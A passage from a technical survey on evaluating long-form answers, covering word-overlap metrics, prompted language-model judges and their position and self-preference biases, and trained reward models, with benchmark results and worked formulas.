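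BARTScore is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to one text after reading another:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The metric measures different qualities depending on which texts are used as $x$ and $y$. When $x$ is the reference and $y$ is the answer, answers that stay close to the reference score higher. When the two are swapped, answers score higher if the model could reconstruct the reference from them, which is closer to measuring coverage. Xu and colleagues used the answer as $x$ and the question as $y$, so their version needs no reference and gives higher scores to answers that are relevant to the question.

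BLEURT takes the reference and the answer together and outputs one number. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) explains that training on human ratings helps BLEURT recognise paraphrases that BLEU misses. Those ratings were of translated sentences, so BLEURT did not learn from them how to weigh a missing point against 100 extra words.

Perplexity uses only the answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

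$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big),$$

and a lower value means more predictable text. A fluent false statement can do as well as a fluent true one. Repetition can even improve the score, because the model can predict the second copy of a sentence from the first.

### Why long text causes trouble

Much of the overlap between two long texts comes from words that any two English texts share. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) compared human answers from ELI5 with Wikipedia paragraphs. About 54% of the words in the answers also occurred in paragraphs retrieved for the question, but 40% occurred in paragraphs picked at random, so roughly three quarters of the overlap didn't depend on a shared topic. When only nouns, names and numbers that weren't in the question were counted, the figures were 29% and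 15%, which means the retrieved paragraphs had almost twice the overlap of the random ones.

Mahapatra and colleagues point out that word-overlap metrics weight all matches equally, although a few words usually carry most of the information. If ten words in a 200-word reference carry the key facts, an answer that gets all ten wrong loses only 5 points of recall. An answer that swaps the percentages of neutrophils and basophils loses nothing on ROUGE-1, because it contains the same words and numbers. BERTScore can optionally give more weight to words that appear in few references, so "basophils" counts for more than "the". This weighting can make key words count for more, but it doesn't detect whether a percentage is matched to the right cell.

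Overlap metrics can score a negated, false statement above a correct paraphrase. If part of the reference on the Yangtze estuary reads "flat ground slows the water", the false statement "flat ground never slows the water" has a word-overlap F1 of 0.91. The correct paraphrase "the river loses speed on level land" shares only "the" and gets 0.17. BERTScore should do better on the paraphrase, but in a long answer it still averages the one token "never" with hundreds of others.

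A single reference also covers only some of the good answers to an open-ended question. One answer might explain traffic jams by road design and another by drivers' reaction times. Both may be right, but a metric with only the first as its reference will give the second a lower score. Extra references help, and evaluators commonly score an answer against each one and keep the highest score.

BERTScore has a more basic problem with very long texts because its usual English model, RoBERTa-large, can process at most 512 tokens at a time. If the software cuts off the rest, it scores a 9,000-token report on its first 6%.

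### High scores for irrelevant answers

Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on 1,507 ELI5 questions, with an average of 12 human answers each, by comparing the scores of real systems with those of two methods that gave obviously useless answers. One method returned a random answer from the training data, and the other copied the question five times.

| Source of the answer | ROUGE-L (0–100) |
|---|---|
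| RAG, a retrieval-based system | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval-based system | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Answers that simply repeated the question scored higher on ROUGE than two published systems. On a separate test set, they beat RAG but came just behind BART + DPR. The question supplies the right names and nouns, and repeating it helps with word order. If the reference mentions two words in the opposite order from the question, one copy of the question can match only one of them, but two copies can match both. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that repetition could also raise ROUGE for short factual answers without adding any facts.

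The paper's system also outscored the human answers on ROUGE-L, yet volunteers preferred the longest human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, with the rest ties. The ROUGE-L comparison was slightly unfair to the human answer, which had one fewer reference to match, but that can hardly explain why the scores contradict such a lopsided preference. Length probably helped the system, whose answers averaged 187 words and scored lower when the researchers shortened them.

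ROUGE-L agreed with people on one comparison, between answers based on relevant documents and answers based on random ones. Switching to random documents changed the ROUGE-L score by only 0.2 points, and volunteers only slightly preferred the answers based on relevant documents (40% to 33%). However, ROUGE-L couldn't separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones, or good human writing from text that drifted off topic.

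The test used one metric and one set of Reddit questions, and the systems were much weaker than current ones. But the fault is in the metric, so better systems don't fix it.

### Twelve metrics against human preferences

Xu and colleagues asked whether other metrics would do better. Their 13 experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers, each pairing a human answer with either another human answer or one from GPT-3. To test the metrics, they combined 129 of these pairs with earlier judgments by non-experts, for a total of 3,478 comparisons of overall quality. Of these, 2,560 came from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering, and 789 from Krishna and colleagues' study.

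The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, for some of the 12 metrics and for a rule that always picks the longer answer. Human annotators agreed with each other on about 80% of the expert pairs and 73% of the WebGPT pairs.

| Evaluator | Expert pairs (129) | WebGPT, human vs model (637) | WebGPT, model vs model (1,923) | ELI5 system, human vs model (419) | ELI5 system, model vs model (370) |
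|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| ROUGE-L | 58 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 61 |
| BLEURT | 62 | 52 | 54 | 42 | 56 |
| BARTScore | 60 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 55 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 60 | 48 | 51 | 28 | 52 |

No metric predicted overall preference reliably. On the expert pairs, the length rule beat every metric in the table, but ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT could be tested on only 109 of the pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. On the largest set, which is more informative, the metrics were right 49–54% of the time and the length rule was right 57% of the time.

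The two ELI5 columns reuse Krishna and colleagues' judgments, so they extend the earlier finding to more metrics but don't confirm it independently. In that data, perplexity matched people's preferences on only 28% of the pairs that compared a human answer with a model answer. People usually preferred the human answer, while the model's text was more predictable.

Xu and colleagues also trained two models on the WebGPT judgments. The better one, a small model called Longformer, reached 59–67%. It was more consistent than any of the metrics but fell well short of human agreement.

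The experts' reasons help explain these results. In a sample of 50 written justifications, 36 mentioned factual accuracy, and completeness was decisive in 12. A similarity score can reflect either quality only indirectly, through the words an answer shares with the reference.

Metrics did somewhat better on narrower questions, such as which answer was more coherent or whether an answer was factually accurate. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the sentences of an answer resemble one another, picked the more coherent answer 59–64% of the time across three sets of pairs. BERTScore reached 69% on one of those sets but only 39% on another. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, matched 69% of 149 judgments of factual accuracy. But on the WebGPT coherence pairs, always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for self-BLEU.

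ROUGE and BERTScore scored the same answer higher in 63% of pairs. Both were close to 50% accurate, so they would have agreed on about 50% of pairs if their errors were independent. The extra agreement probably comes from comparing answers with the same references, so it is weak evidence that either metric is right.

### What the metrics are still good for

Traditional metrics take little computation and are repeatable. The same texts and settings always give the same ROUGE score, whereas a prompted judge may change its verdict between runs. A confident tone or friendly opening also doesn't raise a word-overlap score unless the reference has the same wording. But repeatability depends on using the same settings. Lin tested versions of ROUGE with and without common words and word endings. The number of references also matters. In Papineni and colleagues' tests, the same human translator had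 a BLEU score of 0.35 with four references and 0.26 with two.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against dismissing reference-based metrics. It used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a user's preference, and references written by strong language models. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched users' preferences 74% of the time, compared with 76–78% for two strong reward models and 65% for always choosing the longer answer. By contrast, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) expresses the common view that reference-based metrics correlate poorly with human preferences on long outputs.

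Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 61% with one from a very small Qwen model, which was below the length rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than the Qwen model, but its references gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. Across reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78).

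This conflicts with the ELI5 results less than it seems to. Forum posts are poor references for scoring other answers, while a good model's response may resemble what users want in content, layout and length. Arena pairs can also come from models of very different quality, which makes them easier to rank, and many Arena prompts don't call for long explanations. BLEU worked worst on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different from one another.

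Chang and colleagues then trained models to maximise BLEU, a harsher test because training tends to exploit any weakness in a metric. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, against 45.9 for one trained with a reward model. Scoring with BLEU was up to 48 times faster than with the smaller reward model. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. So BLEU can be hard to game in practice when the references are good, although the ELI5 experiment shows that a deliberate trick can easily game ROUGE-L.

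German law exams provide a more direct test on long answers. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) scored case solutions against expert-written references. On 15 newly written cases, ROUGE correlated at 0.69 with a prompted judge's grades, and BERTScore at 0.48. To check that the judge wasn't just rewarding similarity to the reference, they also used 45 solutions that human examiners had graded blind. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also matches synonyms and word stems, correlated at about 0.72 with the human grades, close to the judge's 0.76. With so few solutions, METEOR's true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.8.

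Nagl and colleagues attribute this to the rigid form of German legal writing. A good solution states the rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and concludes, and it cites the same statutes as the reference. Matching words are therefore a better sign of matching content than they are on Reddit. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) similarly describes traditional metrics as better suited to concise, definite answers. However, the law exams suggest that a predictable form can matter more than brevity.

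Some researchers now limit what they use the metrics for. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) calls BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore weak proxies for quality and uses them only to choose between models and prompts. This puts little weight on the absolute scores but still relies on the ranking. If one model writes much longer answers than another, the choice may depend on whether the metric measures recall or F1.

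## How prompted language models judge long answers

A prompted judge's ranking of two answers depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the order of the texts in the prompt and the software that reads the output. Unlike a traditional metric, the judge has no formula that shows how it will rank the answers, so researchers can only learn by experiment what changes its rankings.

### From prompt to verdict

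Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt for scoring a research report first describes the model as a strict, meticulous and objective expert. It then gives the research task, the whole report and an instruction to return only an overall score from 0 to 10, which a program extracts. The prompt doesn't define quality or specify how heavily to penalize a missing point compared with a poor layout.

A reference answer or a rubric leaves less to the model's judgment. Nagl and colleagues' prompt for German law exams contains the task, the reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, plus a rubric. The steps of a German legal opinion account for 90 of the rubric's 100 points. Ranking systems on those steps alone gave the same order as the full rubric.

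Many prompts also ask for written reasoning before the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made prompted judges popular, tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It failed in 6 when asked to reason step by step and in 3 when given a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

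Extracting the verdict can fail too. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs had no readable verdict, apparently because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Forcing the output into a fixed format almost eliminated the problem. With long answers, Chen and colleagues also found that some prompts exceeded the model's input limit once they included a reference and a rubric, and that some judges refused to score reports about criminal law.

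### Scores, pairs, votes and criteria

Scoring each answer separately takes little compute, but judges tend to give only a few whole-number scores, which produces many ties. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed that judges gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that one score, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated.

Their method, G-Eval, starts with a description of the task and one criterion, such as coherence. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps, which becomes part of the prompt, and then fills in a score. Instead of taking that score at face value, G-Eval weights every possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

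$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i.$$

Suppose the probabilities of scores 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one answer and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8. Liu and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4's probabilities, so they estimated them from 20 scores sampled at temperature 1 (temperature sets how random the output is). *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) still uses this method and adds a reference to the prompt.

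On a set of news summaries with human ratings, weighting raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered its Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues consider the higher tau without weighting misleading because it comes from ties. With or without weighting, G-Eval matched the human ratings of these short texts much more closely than traditional metrics such as BERTScore, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.225.

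Pairwise prompts avoid the problem of scores crowding together on a scale, but the order in which the two answers appear can change the verdict. Han and Kim used Zheng and colleagues' remedy, which is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. Scoring ten answers to one question takes ten judgments, but comparing all 45 pairs in both orders takes 90.

Majority voting takes the most common verdict from several runs or several judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models scoring essays were highly repeatable but that each had its own consistent bias, so averaging more runs of the same model reduced random variation without removing the bias. Votes from different judges can cancel some of these errors, though shared errors limited the gain for Kohli's panel of nine.

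A rubric can also be a list of yes-or-no criteria, with a program adding up the points. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test cases for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria, some of which subtract points. If the criteria name facts that a good answer needs, the total roughly measures coverage. Each answer is scored separately, so answer order doesn't matter. However, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes position bias in rubrics that use a scale, where the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can affect the judge's choice. It proposes rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

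### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias with pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Newer judges are more consistent on ordinary pairs but still show position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested models released up to April 2026. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap on about 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and on 17% from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

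Other tests found higher rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers containing advertisements, and on average 31% of their verdicts failed to follow the answers when the order was swapped. The lowest rate for any judge was 24%. For the three small models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate ranged from 25% to 76%. These differences are probably due in part to how close the compared answers were. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had already ordered by difficulty for students, and found position bias mostly on pairs that were close in that order. Judges that were inconsistent after swaps also tended to produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). *LFQA-HP-1M* tests for circular preferences on long answers.

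The same model can favour the first answer in one study and the second in another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second in both orders 273 times, and whichever came first in both orders 27 times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of 29 questions, the same model's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21. Researchers therefore have to run both orders rather than assume that a given model always favours the same position.

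What researchers do with conflicting verdicts can decide which judge looks better. Chen and colleagues measured order effects on 263 pairs of creative texts, where the human labels contain no ties. Instead of calling conflicts ties, they averaged accuracy over the two orders. A judge that picks the same position both times is right in exactly one order, so each such pair adds half a point. If the judge never calls a tie or fails to answer, its accuracy on the remaining pairs follows from the published figures:

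| Judge (plain prompt) | Pairs decided by position | Accuracy over both orders | Implied accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 59% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 51% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent of these judges, but its accuracy was barely above chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice usually depended on the order of the answers, but when it chose the same answer in both orders, it was right about 72% of the time. Averaging the two orders puts DeepSeek slightly ahead of Kimi. Zheng and colleagues' rule would count conflicting verdicts as ties, and therefore as wrong, which would put Kimi far ahead, at 51% to 27%.

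### A judge's own answers

Early evidence of self-preference was suggestive but weak. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers win rates 10% and 25% higher than people did, but had too little data to call this a bias. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than human-written ones, even in the group where people preferred the human-written summaries. But the people who labelled those summaries barely agreed with one another.

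Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, provide much stronger evidence. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without the writers' names. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 the best, the bias is

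$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

The self-preference score compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't get a self-preference score just for writing well. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the writers' names reduced this bias by 0.09 places, so the bias doesn't depend on judges being told who wrote each answer. It also persisted when the prompt contained no rubric.

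The figure of 1.22 slightly overstates how many places a judge moves its own answer up. The rankings allow no ties, so when each judge moves its own answer up by $b$ places, the other seven drop by $b/7$ on average. The measure then equals $b + b/7 = 8b/7$, so $b$ is about 1.07 places, which is still a large advantage in a ranking of eight.

Even without favouritism, a model that misunderstands a question may write a wrong answer and then judge it correct because of the same misunderstanding. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' measure controls for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's knowledge, so it can't separate favouritism from misunderstanding.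 The cause matters less for a ranking of models, since the judge's own model gains places in both cases.

Precise criteria reduce judges' bias towards their own answers but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". For criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error for its own code, although 97% of its verdicts on the code were right. On instructions like "no commas", only two of twelve judges had a clear bias.

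On HealthBench, where criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 again scored its own answers leniently, but Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. These results use a majority vote of five judges in place of human labels. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise choices than in rubric scoring. They also found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate it.

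### Changes between runs

Judges served from the cloud vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, which should make a model choose its most likely output every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, four judges decided the same comparisons ten times each at this setting. Between any two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% there and 9.7% on AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended prompts. The study didn't isolate the causes, but they likely include small rounding differences when servers process many requests together.

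Most changes in verdict between runs occur in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These changes hardly affected its overall ranking of models, and its top five contained the same models in every run.

A prompted judge's scores for the same response vary more at higher temperatures. In a check on 30 responses for *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical standard deviation across five scores of the same response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The average scores still correlated at about 0.88 with the intended order at every temperature, but the responses were easy to order because they came from three widely separated levels.

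A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across runs (0.992, where 1 is complete agreement) but had the strongest position bias of their 21 judges, so it repeated the same mistake across runs.

### Agreement within the family

These biases differ between judges, so prompted judges can disagree considerably. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B on 66%, so their verdicts differed on at least 30% of pairs.

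On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same two judges agreed with people 85% and 84% of the time, and all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama ranked fifth on this benchmark but second from last on JudgeBench. Newer models improved more at recognising correct answers than at predicting preferences. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but only from 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

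Scores from different judges aren't interchangeable even when the rankings are similar. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the average score for the same MT-Bench answers ranged from 7.6 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 9.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' rankings of models agreed more closely on AlpacaEval (tau of 0.87–0.96) than on Arena-Hard (0.42–0.87), where the answers were truncated.

### LongJudgeBench

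Answers average 194 tokens in MT-Bench and 446 in JudgeBench, against about 9,250 in LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of long texts. It has 1,944 test instances from six datasets:

| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Instances | Mean tokens per text | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Chinese research reports | 200 | 18,013 | Scores from three experts |
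| RealDeepResearch | Chinese and English research reports | 640 | 10,131 | Scores from two annotators, or three if they differ widely |
| SurGE | Structure and content of scientific surveys | 82 | 28,758 | Rankings by two experts |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | Preferences of professional evaluators |
| VerifyBench | Whether a long solution reaches the right answer | 316 | 3,053 | Correctness labels from at least two annotators |
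| MA | Insight in medical reviews | 180 | 4,764 | Preferences of eight graduate students in medicine or biology |

Depending on the dataset, judges scored one text, compared two or ranked four. Except on VerifyBench, Chen and colleagues converted the results into pairwise verdicts and counted how many matched the human verdict, including ties. They tested every judge with a plain prompt, a rubric, a reference, and both a rubric and a reference. The averages below exclude the creative texts, which have no suitable references, to keep the four settings comparable.

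| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

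Qwen3-Max with a reference was the most accurate, at 0.674, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.665. Only 12 of the 32 combinations had an accuracy above 0.60. GPT-5.2 did surprisingly badly for a strong general model. Failed judgments and missed ties count as errors, so a judge can score below 0.5 without preferring the worse text.

The judges often disagreed about long texts. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-Max was right on 71% of the pairs about survey structure and GPT-4o-mini on 23%, so they must have disagreed on at least 48% of the pairs.

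Reference answers raised the judges' average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, but most of the gain came from VerifyBench, where accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.82. VerifyBench is the task closest to marking short answers, because the judge only has to check whether a final answer matches the reference. Across the other datasets in the table, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

Rubrics had equally uneven effects. They raised average accuracy on DeepResearch Bench from 0.55 to 0.71 but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of surveys. Within the survey dataset, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on structure from 0.42 to 0.72 but lowered its accuracy on content from 0.33 to 0.20. Combining a rubric with a reference could also be less accurate than using either alone. Qwen3-Max reached 0.80 on survey structure with a rubric and 0.82 with a reference, but only 0.50 with both.

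Chen and colleagues describe a case where a judge seems to have scored an answer on its breadth rather than its substance. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on the general use of simulation software, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. In another case, a 14,000-token answer about the wrong software feature got 8.85 from the judge and 5.37 from people. Part of these gaps could come from the judge scoring all answers generously, which wouldn't by itself change a ranking. Accuracy fell as texts got longer on three of the datasets but not on the others.

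Qwen3-32B without thinking and with a rubric had the highest rank correlation but came only 20th of the 32 combinations in average accuracy. Its Spearman correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-Max with a reference, and that difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the two order long texts about equally well and that Qwen3-Max matches more individual verdicts.

A reference can seem to help a judge by one statistic and hurt it by another. On the research reports and surveys, giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a reference raised its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.65 but lowered its Spearman correlation from 0.56 to 0.52.

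## How trained judges work and how they differ from prompted ones

Researchers can change what a prompted judge rewards by rewriting its prompt. The MT-Bench prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces, includes an instruction to ignore the answers' length, their order and the assistants' names. A reward model usually takes no such instruction. It learns its preferences from its training data, so if the people or models that judged the answers in that data favoured long ones, it will probably favour them too.

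### Learning to write critiques

Auto-J, Prometheus 2, M-Prometheus, CritiqueLLM and TIGERScore are trained to imitate written evaluations through supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains a question, one or two answers and an evaluation, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that evaluation more probable. TIGERScore lists an answer's errors and gives each a penalty, and the penalties add up to the score. CritiqueLLM writes a critique with a score or a preference. Prometheus 2 merges the weights of two models, one trained to score single answers and the other to compare pairs. M-Prometheus extends the approach to many languages.

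The evaluations used to train judges often come from a stronger "teacher" model. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. For the first Prometheus, GPT-4 generated the questions, answers and evaluations, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024). Auto-J's training verdicts came from people who had compared answers on Chatbot Arena and for WebGPT. A judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations learns to copy GPT-4's preferences, so even a perfect copy would repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

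Developers who already know the correct verdicts can use them to sort the teacher's evaluations. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge only on evaluations that reach the correct verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses evaluations that reach the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to make the first kind more likely than the second. Neither method checks the reasoning, so an evaluation that reaches the correct verdict for a false reason still counts as a good example.

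### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

To build a scalar reward model, such as those in the Skywork series, developers take a language model and add an output layer that produces a single number. Each training example is a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. If $r(x, y)$ is the model's score for an answer, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

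The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first answer wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to rank systems, with each answer's strength set to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the preferred answer a 69% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Training would then raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other more than twice as strongly as in the first case.

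Adding 10 to both answers' scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Scores for answers to different questions may therefore not be comparable, which is a problem when averaging them to rank systems.

The loss also has no term for ties. If people split 60–40 over similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which means $d$ is about 0.41. A small difference can therefore indicate that people were divided, but someone still has to choose the cutoff for a tie.

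A trained judge can learn length bias the same way it learns any other preference. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, the judge can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, even if people preferred those answers for their content.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning reward models, such as RM-R1, write an analysis before they choose an answer. RM-R1's training combines imitation of stronger models' analyses with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several analyses of the same pair of answers, and training makes those that end in the correct verdict more likely. This stage doesn't require explanations from a stronger model, but because the reward depends only on the verdict, the analysis may not reliably explain why the judge chose an answer.

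A trained judge's output format affects how it ranks answers. A scalar reward model can't produce circular preferences, because its scores always put the answers in order. RM-R1 can produce them because it compares answers in pairs, and so can a prompted judge.

### Short pairs with a clear winner

The preference data that developers train judges on consists mostly of short answers, and nearly every pair has a winner. Test sets give a rough guide to the lengths. Chen and colleagues found that answers average 177 tokens in PreferenceBench, which was released with the judge Prometheus 2, and 195 in RewardBench. A trained judge may therefore have seen few examples that required weighing a missing key point against a thousand extra words.

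Singh and colleagues' training pairs always contain one correct and one incorrect answer. This suits the loss function, but a judge trained on them learns nothing about ties. Fan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training is one reason reward models did poorly on LFQA-E, where annotators could call a tie.

### LFQA-HP-1M

Jahan and colleagues compared trained and prompted evaluators on a dataset of long answers, with 1.3 million preference pairs on about 300,000 questions. It combines Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues' collection and SHP-2, a set of Reddit and Stack Exchange threads. Nearly all the pairs come from SHP-2, since the other two sources have only about 50,000 between them. In SHP-2, a comment counts as better than an earlier one if it has a higher score despite having had less time to collect votes, so nobody necessarily compared the two answers.

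For the evaluator tests, Jahan and colleagues drew a more balanced sample of 5,074 pairs, including 750 each from Chatbot Arena and Xu and colleagues' collection. They scored every answer on nine features and trained a logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred:

| Feature | What produced the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Prompted language model | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Prompted language model | 0.41 |
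| Conciseness | Lexical density (a word-based formula) | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | Prompted language model | 0.12 |
| Fluency | Prompted language model | 0.09 |
| Factuality | VeriScore, which uses a prompted language model | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Small trained classifier | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Prompted language model | −0.31 |

The regression is in effect a very small reward model. It multiplies the difference between the two answers on each feature by that feature's weight, adds up the results and applies $\sigma$. If coherence is kept on its original five-point scale, one extra point raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 64%, other things being equal.

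The negative weight for relevance is odd. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance may hardly differ between the two answers, or that wordy answers get high relevance scores but lose. The weight could also be negative because relevance overlaps with completeness and coherence, which similar prompts measure. When features overlap, a regression can give one of them a negative weight even if people like it.

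The logistic regression and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each right on 68.3% of the test pairs, and Llama-4 Scout on 68.4%. GPT-4o reached 69.4%, or 69.8% when its prompt defined the nine features. ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the same sample as the regression, reached 66.4%. The paper gives two sizes for the test set, but only the larger, 1,416 pairs, fits its error counts. With that many pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the ranking of these evaluators is uncertain. In a second run at temperature 1, Gemini (69.3%) scored higher than GPT-4o (68.2%).

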